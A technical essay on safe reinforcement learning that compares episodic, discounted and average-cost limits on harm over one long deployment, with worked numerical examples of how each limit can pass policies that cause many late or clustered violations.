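# Episodic, discounted and average-cost safety constraints over a single deployment lifetime

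## Constrained decision problems and three ways to add up harm over time

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of decisions and collects reward while keeping harm within a stated limit. Engineers have used CMDPs to control queues and communication networks. They are also the usual starting point in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error under safety requirements. The model assigns a number for harm to each step, so limiting harm over a longer period requires a rule for combining these numbers. Three rules have a long history: a sum over an episode of fixed length, a sum that gives less weight to later steps, and an average over an endless run. The choice matters a great deal when someone deploys a single agent once, for a long but finite time, and cannot undo a failure.

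### Decision processes with a cost

A robot that carries parcels in a warehouse can serve as an example. Its state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as its position, battery charge and load. At each step the robot takes an action, such as driving on or waiting. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. On a wet floor, driving on might move the robot one metre with probability 0.95 and send it sliding with probability 0.05. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Each step also brings a reward, such as 1 for a parcel that reaches its shelf.

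A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) considers, as its widest class, policies in which each choice can depend on the whole history so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, possibly with some randomness, and a simple policy assigns a single action to each state.

A CMDP gives each step a cost, which stands for harm, as well as a reward. In the examples here the cost is 0 or 1, and a step with cost 1 is a violation. The goal is to find the policy with the most reward among those whose accumulated cost stays within a budget. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives the general case, with several costs that each have their own bound, and counts a policy as feasible if it meets all the bounds. One cost is enough to show the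 differences that matter here. A budget above zero allows some violations and limits only their expected accumulated cost. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a reactor with a maximum temperature, where the constraint keeps the expected cost low over many episodes but the temperature can still exceed the maximum in individual episodes.

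In a toy problem with a single state, an agent can handle a parcel at each step either quickly, for a reward of 1 and a 2% chance of a violation, or carefully, for a reward of 0.6 and no chance of a violation. The budget is an average of 0.005 violations per step. Always handling parcels quickly would average 0.02 violations per step, which exceeds the budget, while always handling them carefully would use none of it. The best policy chooses at random at each step, with a 25% probability of quick handling. It averages 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 violations and a reward of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7 per step.

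Beutler and Ross proved a similar result for limits on average cost in general, given finitely many states and a condition on which states the system can reach. If any policy can meet the limit, then some optimal policy is either simple or a coin-toss mixture of two simple ones. Their method multiplies the cost by a weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, subtracts the result from the reward, and solves the ordinary unconstrained problem. In the toy case the right weight is 20 per violation, because it gives the two ways of handling a parcel equal value (1 − 20 × 0.02 = 0.6). The weight alone would leave the agent indifferent between them, so the coin toss is needed to bring its average cost exactly to the limit.

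### The three constraints

Write c_t for the cost at step t, counting from t = 0, and E[…] for the expected value, the average over all the ways in which chance could make the run go. The episodic constraint limits the expected cost over H steps from a fresh start:

E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{H−1}] ≤ d

Whoever sets this limit must choose both the horizon H and the budget d. The formula suits tasks that have a natural end, such as board games, and then reset to a fresh starting state. Current benchmarks use it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, test simulated robots in episodes of at most 1,000 steps with a budget of 25. In their locomotion tasks, each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the total. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same undiscounted sum for agents that learn from recorded data.

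The discounted constraint covers an endless sequence of steps and multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1:

E[c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + …] ≤ d

The weights shrink geometrically and add up to 1/(1−γ), so the sum stays finite however long the run lasts. This total is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps that contribute much to the sum. The designer has to choose γ instead of H. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is among the recent works that define a CMDP this way. A budget for a discounted sum is hard to interpret because 0.01 of a discounted violation doesn't correspond to any count of real events. *Safe CoR* (2024), a method that combines imitation with safe reinforcement learning, writes the limit as d/(1−γ), which makes d something like a rate per step.

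The average-cost constraint divides the total by the number of steps and lets that number grow without bound:

lim (N → ∞) E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{N−1}] / N ≤ d

The average-cost constraint requires only a budget, with no horizon or discount factor. However, the limit that defines the average may not exist. If an agent alternates between good behaviour and violations, with each stretch ten times as long as the one before, its running average keeps swinging up and down. Beutler and Ross handle this by using the upper end of the swings (the limit superior) for cost and the lower end for reward, so the constraint must hold even at the unfavourable end.

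This third constraint must be defined as a limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. Gu and colleagues include a "mean valued" constraint in their list of cumulative constraints, which divides the total cost of T steps by T, with T finite. This is equivalent to an episodic budget, because the mean cost over T steps is at most d/T exactly when the total is at most d.

### Where the formulas came from, and which ones are in use

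When Beutler and Ross wrote, finite-horizon and discounted problems already appeared to predominate, which they attributed partly to their being the easiest to analyse. They argued for using the average cost because of the systems they had in mind. A communication network handles an enormous number of messages in a short time, so discounting over its useful life is negligible, and it quickly settles into a steady pattern. They listed "the prevalence of system crashes" among the things a designer might want to limit.

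*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) traces the CMDP to work by Kallenberg in 1983, Ross in 1985 and Altman in 1999. Later writers on safe reinforcement learning routinely cite Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, for the definition. The book has separate chapters on discounted, expected average and total cost, and its closing part covers the links between them as the discount factor changes or the horizon tends to infinity. Zhang and Ross state the basic link for a fixed policy, in processes where every policy settles into a single long-run pattern: (1−γ) times the discounted sum approaches the long-run average as γ approaches 1. This result describes a limit, but a deployment lasts for a definite number of steps and its designer picks a definite γ. At such values, the constraints can admit quite different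 policies.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give the most systematic guide to current usage in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They describe seven common formulations, all with a finite episode length H. None uses the long-run average, though they note in a footnote that the key ideas extend to infinite and undiscounted problems. The first formulation, a limit on expected cumulative cost, accounts for 23 of the 47 entries in their table of algorithms. They attribute its popularity to mathematical convenience. A sum of costs has the same form as a sum of rewards, so a multiplier can combine the two into one quantity, and methods for ordinary reinforcement learning carry over.

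The second formulation limits the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states, which is the first formulation with a cost of 0 or 1. Three others limit the cost of each step. One limits the expected cost, and the other two require the actual cost to stay within a threshold with probability one, with the threshold fixed in one and changing in the other. Another requires the total cost of the episode to stay within budget with probability one. The last, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. If H is the whole lifetime, this becomes a lifetime chance constraint. The formulations include neither a limit on the expected average cost nor a sample-path constraint, which requires the average cost along the actual run to stay within the limit with probability one.

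Research on learning has also neglected average-cost limits. As late as 2020, Singh, Gupta and Shroff wrote in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* that they believed theirs was the only work on learning without episodes under such limits.

Episodic and discounted sums often appear together. The survey's first formulation has both an episode length and a discount factor. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, the algorithms learn from discounted costs but the evaluation adds up undiscounted ones, so an agent can be scored under a different constraint from the one it was trained on.

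### Harm that passes and harm that stays

Very different events can have the same cost. When the warehouse robot scrapes a shelf, it drives on, and the next step is no more dangerous than the last. Such a violation is recoverable and can happen again. When the robot falls down a stairwell, the run is over. The robot could also keep running but get permanently wedged in a fire exit. This is a trap, meaning a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which it does badly forever. Falls and traps both count as terminal harm because no later decision by the agent can make up for them.

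Much of the theory assumes that no harm is terminal. Beutler and Ross require that under every simple policy the system can get from any state to one particular reference state. If that state is normal operation, a crash is an interruption, and it is natural to limit how often crashes occur. Wachi and colleagues note that conventional reinforcement learning relies on a similar assumption, ergodicity, by which a suitable policy can take the agent from any state to any other. They add that this assumption fails in many applications, because an agent "cannot recover on its own after catastrophic actions". The definitions of safety that Gu and colleagues collect also differ in whether they allow for recovery. Under one definition, an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state. Under another, due to Moldovan and Abbeel, an agent is safe if it can get back to each state it visits from any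 other state it visits, which leaves room for reversible errors.

The lifetime total also depends on how the model counts terminal harm. Suppose the robot wrecks itself at step 3,000 of a planned 10,000. If the model assigns the wreck a cost of 1 and then stops counting, the total is 1, the same as for a single scrape. If the model treats the wreck as a trap that adds a cost of 1 at every remaining step, the total is 7,000. Simulated episodes that end early follow the first method, since no cost accrues after the end, however the episode ended. The example below uses the second method because it counts a wreck as much worse than a scrape, at least when costs are summed over the whole lifetime.

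### A running example

Suppose an agent has a lifetime of L = 10,000 steps, with one start and no restart, and each step has a cost of 0 or 1. The designer tolerates 0.0001 violations per step, or one expected violation per lifetime, and converts this rate into a budget for each of the three constraints. With H = 100, the episodic budget is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is also 100 steps, and the conversion in *Safe CoR* gives a discounted budget of 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.01. The average-cost budget is the rate itself, 0.0001 per step.

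These budgets match exactly for any policy whose expected cost is the same number q at every step. Its episodic cost is 100q, its discounted cost is 100q and its average cost is q, so it meets all three limits or none of them. A policy can meet some limits and not others only if its expected cost varies over time. The rate is strict by the standards of the field. Tetteh and Fleming use a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step, which is 250 times as high.

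Four policies serve as test cases.

| Policy | When it violates | What it might represent |
|---|---|---|
| A | At each step, independently, with probability 0.0001 | A robot that scrapes a shelf once in a long while |
| B | Never in the first 1,000 steps, then at every step | A seal that holds until it wears out and then leaks for good |
| C | At each of the first 1,000 steps, then never | A controller that does damage until its tuning is complete |
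| D | With probability 0.0001, by a single draw at the start, at every step for ever; otherwise never | A rare design fault, present from the first day or not at all |

The definitions continue past step 10,000, when the deployment ends, because the discounted and average-cost formulas cover an endless run. The definitions also specify only when violations occur, so the sequence of costs under policy B is the same whether the agent fell into a trap at step 1,000 or could stop but keeps choosing the harmful action.

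The theory covers all four policies. Policy A can be stationary, since the agent needs only a fresh random draw at each step. B and C depend on the time step, which a policy based on the whole history can get by counting the steps so far. D also fits, because the agent can violate at step 0 with probability 0.0001 and then repeat whatever it did at step 0. The optimal policies of Beutler and Ross randomize as A does, with a new draw at every step, whereas D uses a single draw for the agent's whole lifetime.

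## Episodic budgets and what the reset contributes

The episodic budget in the running example allows an expected cost of 0.01 over 100 steps from a fresh start. A lifetime of 10,000 steps contains 100 segments of that length, and the budget applies to each segment only if something returns the agent to a fresh start after every 100 steps.

### One cycle of an episodic problem

An episode begins with a start state drawn from a fixed distribution. The warehouse robot, for example, might start charged and empty in one of several loading bays. The agent follows its policy for H steps, the costs of those steps add up to the episode's total, and the reset then draws a new start state from the same distribution. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) writes the reset into the transition probabilities, so that after step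 H the next state comes from the start distribution regardless of the current state and action. *Deep SPI* (2025) uses an equivalent device, a reset state from which the process returns to its initial state with probability one. In both cases, the reset is part of the environment and never fails.

Most reinforcement learning depends on this cycle. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard framework lets a learner draw a new start state whenever it needs one, whereas an agent without resets draws only one. They put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. For mostly autonomous robots, they suggest that it may be reasonable to arrange human help every few hours or days, or once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. At that rate, the 10,000-step lifetime in the running example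 would usually end before any help arrived.

### Repair, independence and a familiar start

The most obvious benefit of a reset is that it undoes failures. If the robot falls into a trap at step 40 and incurs a cost of 1 per step from then on, a reset at step 100 limits the total cost to 60. Without a reset, the total reaches 9,960 by the end of the 10,000-step lifetime.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) measured how much agents rely on resets. Their simulated tasks have a setting that makes mistakes harder to undo while leaving a safe route to the goal. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table, and the setting moves the goals closer to the edge, where an object can fall out of reach. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an unrecoverable state rose from 0.10 to 0.95 for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents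 with them. The researchers then added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in an unrecoverable state, so the earlier failures came from the permanence of the falls and not from the difficulty of the task. In a navigation task, methods designed for constrained reinforcement learning also got trapped.

A reset repairs the system that the agent controls, but it doesn't undo harm to anyone else. If the robot injures a worker in the third episode, the worker is still injured in the fourth. Resets that carry no penalty can also give an agent less reason to avoid failure. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compares agents that count reward only up to the next reset with agents that also count reward after it. In most of the simulated locomotion tasks, the second group earned more reward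 per step but needed more resets, probably because a fall ends all further reward for the first group and only interrupts it for the second. In *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, Nguyen and Cheng (2023) likewise warn that an agent maximizing reward over an endless run may use resets to its advantage. Anyone who relies on resets in such a run should therefore count each one as a cost.

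Resets also make episodes independent. If every episode starts with a fresh draw from the same distribution, and the agent follows the same policy with fresh randomness, then events in one episode have no effect on the next. An incomplete reset doesn't achieve this. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a reset changes only the simulated robot's body and leaves the rest of the scene as it was. In a warehouse with such resets, a box that the robot knocked into the aisle would still be there in the next episode.

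Finally, a reset returns the agent to states where its designers have tested it. Sharma and colleagues found that resets keep an agent close to its start and goal states, whereas agents without them drift into other regions. In one task, where a gripper moves a mug around a table, they tested trained policies from starting positions spread evenly over the table. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, compared with 2% and 14.3% for two methods trained with very few. These figures measure task success, not harm, so they are only indirect evidence about safety, but they do show that good results from the usual start states do not always carry over to other states.

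### How a small risk per episode adds up

Suppose an episode contains at least one violation with probability p. If episodes are independent, the agent gets through K of them without a violation with probability (1−p) multiplied by itself K times. The risk over all K episodes is therefore

P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1−p)^K

Policy A, which uses the entire episodic budget, completes a 100-step episode without a violation with probability 0.9999^100 = 0.99005, so p = 0.00995, or about 1%. Over a lifetime of 100 episodes, its probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99005^100 = 0.632, even though it meets the episodic constraint and is about 99% safe in any single episode.

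The lifetime risk is 1% when the risk per episode, p, satisfies 1 − (1−p)^100 = 0.01, which gives p = 0.0001005, or about 0.01%. A policy that violates independently at each step would have to average about one violation per million steps, a hundredth of policy A's rate.

The multiplication above fails if episodes influence each other, but the lifetime risk is still at most Kp, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality.

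| Episodes | Policy A, independent episodes | Union bound for policy A's p | A policy with p = 0.01%, independent episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.3% | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 95.0% | above 100%, so no information | 3.0% |

Without independence, the true lifetime risk can lie anywhere between p and Kp, depending on how the episodes are connected. Policy D is at the lower end because it makes a single draw at the start. Its risk is 0.0001 both in each block of 100 steps and over the whole lifetime, while the union bound gives 0.01. A part that fails exactly once in 100 episodes, with each episode equally likely, is at the upper end. Its risk is 1% per episode and 100% over the lifetime.

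Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, note that the union bound is conservative, especially over long horizons. But a designer who divides a lifetime risk of 1% equally among 100 episodes gets 0.01% for each, which is almost exact if the episodes are independent. The bound is looser when violations cluster in the same runs, as they do under policy D. Schmid and colleagues also observe that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. For any fixed p above zero, the probability of staying safe also approaches zero as K grows, so a claim about lifetime risk needs a stated number of episodes.

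### When nothing resets the agent

Without the reset, the episodic constraint covers only steps 0 to 99 of the 10,000-step lifetime. Policy B, whose violations begin at step 1,000, therefore passes with a cost of zero.

A designer could instead cut the lifetime into blocks of 100 steps and apply the budget to each block. Each block would then start in the state where the previous one ended. Nguyen and Cheng study learning in this setting, with outside help only after a failure. They describe it as solving a sequence of different CMDPs rather than the same CMDP many times, because the start states now depend on what the agent did earlier. They have to assume that from each start state in the sequence, some policy can avoid failure, and they show that assuming this only for the first start state isn't enough.

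That assumption can fail because of how an episodic agent treats the end of an episode. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 for each step of ordinary work on level floor, at no risk. At the last step of each episode, it can either collect a parcel from a wet ramp, which earns 1 and leaves it standing on the slope, or wait on the level floor, which earns 0. A robot on the slope has a 50% chance of sliding into a shelf at the next step. The slide is a violation, but the robot can go back to work afterwards.

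Over 100 steps, collecting the parcel brings a reward of 100 and waiting brings 99. Both choices have a cost of zero, because the slide would happen at step 100, after the episode has ended. The best policy for the episodic problem therefore collects the parcel. With a real reset this is also the right decision, since somebody takes the robot off the ramp before it can slide. Without a reset, a lifetime of 10,000 steps contains 99 hand-overs and an expected 49.5 slides, while the designer tolerates one violation. Waiting on the level floor would prevent all of these slides and reduce the reward by about 1%. If the ramp led to a stairwell, half of all robots with this policy would be lost at the first hand-over.

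Replanning at the start of each block doesn't solve the problem. A block that begins on the slope has an expected cost of at least 0.5 whatever the agent does next, which is fifty times the budget, so no policy can meet the constraint from there. The agent made the harmful decision in the previous block, where it incurred no cost.

Wear has a similar effect, but over more steps. Suppose the robot's brakes last 120 steps and take 5 steps to service. In a 100-step episode that starts with new brakes, servicing them lowers the reward from 100 to 95 and prevents no violations, so the best episodic policy never services them. If nobody replaces the brakes at step 100, they fail 20 steps later. Planning afresh does help here if the robot can detect the wear, because there is still time to service the brakes.

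The boundary effect also appears in stricter definitions of safety. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) limit the mean cost of every single action. They count an action as safe if it meets this limit and every state it can lead to still offers a safe way to continue. They identify these states by working backwards from the end of the episode, starting by counting every state after the last step as safe. Collecting the parcel from the ramp would pass this test, because it has no cost of its own and the slope counts as a safe place to finish.

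Part of the remedy lies in how an agent learns the value of the final state. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) summarizes work by Pardo and colleagues, who distinguish an episode that truly ends, as when a game is over, from one that the trainer cuts off at a time limit. After a true ending, the future is correctly worth zero. After a cutoff, the agent should still include an estimate of what would have come next. Pardo and colleagues showed that treating the two alike biases the agent's estimates. If the robot included estimated future cost at the cutoff, it would assign the slope a high cost even at step 99.

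When Sharma and colleagues trained a standard algorithm with resets at intervals ranging from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, performance fell sharply as resets became rarer. They attributed this partly to long chains of estimates, each of which depends on the next. To shorten the chains, they treated the future as worth zero at every 1,000th step. This worked for a simulated cheetah running on an endless plane, where the state at each cut-off hardly mattered because one stretch of ground is as good as another. It failed for a simulated fish that had to reach a target, because the fish had to undo its success before it could practise again.

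### What episodic learning theory counts

An agent that learns during deployment adds another source of harm, because it has to try policies whose cost it doesn't yet know. Theorists usually study this over K episodes with a reset after each. The agent chooses a policy for each episode based on what it has seen so far. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy that meets the budget.

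They also measure how far it exceeds the budget. The technical literature calls this "constraint violation", but the word "overrun" avoids confusion with a violation in the sense of a single harmful step. Write J_k for the expected cost of the policy used in episode k, and d for the budget. Yu and colleagues describe three standards:

- The net overrun adds up J_k − d over all episodes, so a cautious episode cancels a harmful one.
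- The hard overrun adds up only the positive differences, max(0, J_k − d).
- Zero overrun requires J_k ≤ d in every episode.

Under a budget of 0.01, an agent that alternates between policies with expected costs of 0.02 and 0 has a net overrun of zero after 100 episodes, but a hard overrun of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Yu and colleagues note that such swings occur in practice. Many algorithms keep the hard overrun to roughly the square root of K, apart from factors that depend on the size of the problem. The average overrun per episode then shrinks towards zero, but the total can still grow under this guarantee. The agent may also exceed the budget most at the beginning, when it knows least. Zuo and colleagues prove a bound that grows similarly for their step-by-step limit. They add up every excess over all steps and episodes, so a step below the limit can't make up for one above it, and they don't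 assume that the agent knows a safe policy in advance.

An agent can achieve zero overrun if it starts with a safe policy. Zuo and Stradi (2026) prove one of the strongest results of this kind in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, for a setting where the transition probabilities are unknown and the reward may change arbitrarily between episodes. They assume the agent is given a baseline policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, and an upper bound b on that cost. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, has a high probability of keeping the expected cost within budget in every episode of learning.

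The algorithm explores by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode. It first calculates w, a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's expected cost. If w is above the budget d, it runs the baseline, whose expected cost is b, for the whole episode with probability (w − d)/(w − b), and the new policy otherwise. Suppose d = 0.01, b = 0.002 and w = 0.05. The baseline then runs with probability 0.04/0.048 = 0.833, and the expected cost is 0.833 × 0.002 + 0.167 × 0.05 = 0.01, exactly the budget. The constraint holds because the average includes the coin toss, but in one episode out of six the agent runs a policy whose expected cost may be five times the budget.

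This rule allows almost no learning under the strict budget of the running example. At the start the agent knows nothing about a new policy, so MA-OPS assumes that the policy could violate at all 100 steps, which gives w = 100. The chance of trying it is then (0.01 − 0.002)/(100 − 0.002), or about one in 12,500 episodes, and the whole lifetime is only 100 episodes. The method is far more practical with the looser budget that Tetteh and Fleming use, 25 in 1,000 steps. With a baseline cost of 5, the agent would explore in about one episode out of 50 from the start.

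Zuo and Stradi also prove that some of this delay is unavoidable. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, the regret of MA-OPS grows as √K/ρ + 1/(mρ), where m is the margin by which the baseline is known to stay below the budget and ρ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. They construct cases with single-step episodes in which every algorithm that stays within budget has at least this much regret. The second term comes from the time spent on the baseline before the agent has enough evidence to leave it.

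Methods in this line of work commonly need a baseline policy. Yu and colleagues explain that an agent without one starts with no information and so can hardly meet the budget in its first episodes. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same assumption for agents with several goals. They suggest that a self-driving car could use as its baseline a rule-based controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and keeps to strict speed limits. If such a policy is known but its cost is not, they can still guarantee zero overrun by estimating the cost conservatively. If neither is known, they guarantee that the total overrun stays below a constant, however many episodes follow.

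All of these guarantees concern expected cost and rely on the reset to begin each new episode. An agent that followed policy A in all 100 episodes would have zero overrun, since its expected cost never exceeds 0.01, but it would still have a 63.2% chance of at least one violation.

### Where resets are real

The episodic form is a good choice when the deployment really does reset between episodes. Some industrial jobs consist of short tasks that a machine can easily set up again. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a trash-sorting facility, where a deployed robot can try the task repeatedly. In such cases the boundary effect may do no harm, because the state at the end of one task does not affect what follows. Episodic budgets also add up over longer periods. If each of K episodes has an expected cost of at most d, the expected total is at most Kd, whether or not the episodes are independent.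 In the running example, this bound equals the designer's limit of one expected violation per lifetime.

Simulators provide the most complete resets. Shaik and Venkataraman's software can save a simulation's full state, search for a way to recover from it, and then restore the saved state exactly. They acknowledge that nobody can do this with a physical robot.

Independent episodes also make it possible to measure risk. If p were 1%, a test of 300 episodes would finish without a violation only about 5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that p is lower. Equally good evidence that p is below 0.01%, the level needed for a lifetime risk of 1%, requires about 30,000 clean episodes, which is feasible in a fast simulator. The result applies to a deployed agent only if the simulator is accurate and the agent also returns to a fresh start every 100 steps.

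## Discounted budgets and the late violations they barely count

A discounted budget covers the whole run, so it counts violations after the first 100 steps even without a reset. Policy B passed the episodic test because its violations begin at step 1,000, after the episode has ended. The discounted sum includes those violations, but with γ = 0.99 their weight is so small that policy B passes again.

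### Scoring the four policies

With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step t adds 0.99^t to the discounted sum. This weight is 1 at step 0, 0.366 at step 100 and 0.0066 at step 500. By step 1,000 it is 0.000043, so it would take about 23,000 violations with that weight to equal one at step 0. The first 100 steps account for 63% of the total weight, and the first 1,000 account for 99.996%.

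Policy B violates at step 1,000 and at every step after it, and each weight is 0.99 times the one before. Its discounted cost is therefore

γ^1000 + γ^1001 + γ^1002 + … = γ^1000/(1−γ) = 0.0000432 × 100 = 0.0043

This is less than half the budget of 0.01, although the policy violates in 9,000 of the 10,000 steps. Policy C violates only in the first 1,000 steps, but its discounted cost is 99.996, about 10,000 times the budget. The constraint therefore rejects policy C but accepts a policy with nine times as many violations. Policies A and D both have an expected cost of 0.0001 at every step and use up the budget exactly.

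An agent can arrive at policy B by ordinary optimization. Suppose the warehouse robot has a hydraulic seal that lasts 1,000 steps and then leaks, and each step of leaking is a violation. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step of work, and a leak doesn't slow it down. Replacing the seal takes 5 steps, which earn no reward. Never replacing the seal earns the most reward and has a discounted cost of 0.0043, so it is the best policy that meets the constraint. Nine replacements would prevent every leak in the 10,000-step lifetime but would take 45 steps away from work.

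### How an unspent budget grows

The same effect appears in the budget that remains as the run goes on. Write b_t for the limit on discounted cost from step t onwards, with the weights starting again from 1. The original constraint is

E[c_0] + γ(E[c_1] + γE[c_2] + …) ≤ b_0

Subtracting the first cost and dividing by γ gives the limit on everything that follows:

b_1 = (b_0 − E[c_0])/γ

The same reasoning applies at every later time. If the agent takes no risk for t steps, its remaining budget is b_0/γ^t. With γ = 0.99, an unspent budget grows by about 1% per step and doubles every 69 steps.

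| Clean steps so far | Remaining budget | What the budget allows from there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | A 1% chance of a single violation at the next step |
| 100 | 0.027 | A 2.7% chance of a single violation at the next step |
| 459 | 1.01 | One certain violation at the next step |
| 917 | 100.6 | A violation at every later step |

A violation at every step gives a discounted cost of 100, so no sequence of violations can exceed that. After 917 steps without a violation, the constraint therefore allows any sequence of violations in the remaining 9,083 steps.

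Whether an agent gains by saving up its budget depends on how the designer discounts reward. In the parcel example, each step of quick handling earns 0.4 more reward than careful handling and carries a 2% chance of a violation. Under the discounted budget of 0.01, the robot can work carefully for 528 steps and quickly ever after, with an expected 189 violations over its lifetime. It can also spread the risk evenly and work quickly in 0.5% of all steps, with an expected one violation. If the designer discounts reward at the same rate as cost, the two plans are worth almost the same, because the extra reward is discounted as heavily as the violations. If the designer does not discount reward, the first plan earns about 3,790 more over the lifetime than careful handling throughout, and the second earns 20 more.

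One remedy is to reapply the original budget of 0.01 at every step. The robot with the ageing seal would then find at step 84 that its plan no longer meets the limit, and it would have 916 steps left in which to replace the seal. This works because the robot can still prevent the damage. If it had made an irreversible mistake at step 0 that did no damage until step 1,000, the warning at step 84 would come too late.

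Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, build a controller around a budget that changes in this way. They limit the discounted sum of the probabilities that a system is outside its permitted range at each step, which is the discounted constraint with a cost of 1 for each step out of range. The controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first action, observes the result and plans again. Random disturbances to the system can be arbitrarily large, so no controller can guarantee that it stays in range. Discounting lets them ensure that each new planning problem has a solution if the first one does.

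They achieve this by recalculating the remaining budget at every step from the previous plan and the latest disturbance. On average, the new budget is at most the old one minus the amount spent, all divided by γ, so they point out that it can rise as well as fall. They also prove that, with a standard choice of settings, the controller gradually comes to act as if there were no constraint. They expected this because a discounted constraint "ignores asymptotic behaviour".

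In Yan and colleagues' numerical example, γ is 0.9 and the limit is 3.5. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 steps each, the discounted sum was 0.83. They attribute the large margin to Chebyshev's inequality, a cautious bound on the probability of large deviations that uses only means and variances. The test confirms that the controller meets its constraint, but it is hard to tell from the discounted sum alone how often the system went out of range. A value of 0.83 could come from an average of less than one violation per run, if the violations came early, or from 76 violations in the last 76 steps. The limit is looser still. After ten steps without a violation, it would allow one at every later step, since 10 × 0.9^10 = 3.49. The controller's other goal, keeping the system near a target, restrains it later on, and Yan and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run average for that goal.

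### Discounting as a random lifetime

Discounting has a more favourable interpretation. Suppose that after each step the run continues with probability γ and otherwise ends, whatever the agent has done. Write T for the last step of the run. The run includes step t only if it has continued t times in a row, so

P(T ≥ t) = γ^t

A violation at step t does harm only if the run gets that far. The expected number of violations before the end is therefore

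P(T ≥ 0)E[c_0] + P(T ≥ 1)E[c_1] + P(T ≥ 2)E[c_2] + … = E[c_0] + γE[c_1] + γ²E[c_2] + …

This equals the discounted sum. With a cost of 1 at every step, the same formula gives the average length of the run, 1/(1−γ), so the effective horizon is the mean lifetime. Policy B's low score is therefore correct for an agent with a mean lifetime of 100 steps. Only about one such agent in 23,000 reaches step 1,000, and an agent that does then runs for another 100 steps on average, with a violation at every step.

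Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) use this equivalence in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, which studies how to keep an agent inside a safe set for a chosen number of steps. Their derivation mistakenly weights the cost at step t by γ^t(1−γ), the probability that the run ends exactly there, instead of γ^t, the probability that it reaches that step. Their total is therefore 1−γ times the correct one. For a cost of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, it comes to 1, although the run lasts 100 steps on average. The error doesn't change which policy is best, because it scales the totals for all policies equally, but a designer who used the formula to set a budget in this example would be wrong by a factor of 100.

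The random-lifetime interpretation is only useful if γ matches the real mean lifetime. For a mean of 10,000 steps, γ has to be 0.9999, and the tolerated rate of 0.0001 per step becomes a budget of 1. Policy B then has a discounted cost of 10,000 × 0.9999^1000 = 9,048, which is far over budget. Even the last of 10,000 steps has a weight of 0.368, so a policy that meets the budget can have at most 1/0.368 = 2.72 expected violations over those steps. The same argument with γ = 0.99 gives a limit of about 4 × 10^41 violations, far more than the number of steps.

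The distribution of lifetimes matters as well as the mean. An agent whose run ends with the same probability at every step has the same expected remaining lifetime after 9,000 steps as it had at the start. With γ = 0.9999, half of all runs would end within about 7,000 steps and one in twenty would last longer than about 30,000. A deployment planned for exactly 10,000 steps reaches each of them with probability 1, so the appropriate weights are 1 up to the end and 0 afterwards, which gives the episodic sum with H equal to the whole lifetime. For a machine that wears out, the designer could weight each step by the measured probability of reaching it.

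Paternain and colleagues also assume that the length of the run is independent of what happens in it, but an agent's behaviour often affects how long it lasts. Suppose a gentle driving style extends the robot's mean life from 100 steps to 1,000, with 0.0001 violations per step. Discounting at 0.99 gives a total of 0.01, but the expected number of violations is 0.1. Discounting can also overstate the number. If operators shut the robot down at its first leak, policy B can never have more than one violation, and its expected number under a mean life of 100 steps falls from 0.0043 to 0.000043.

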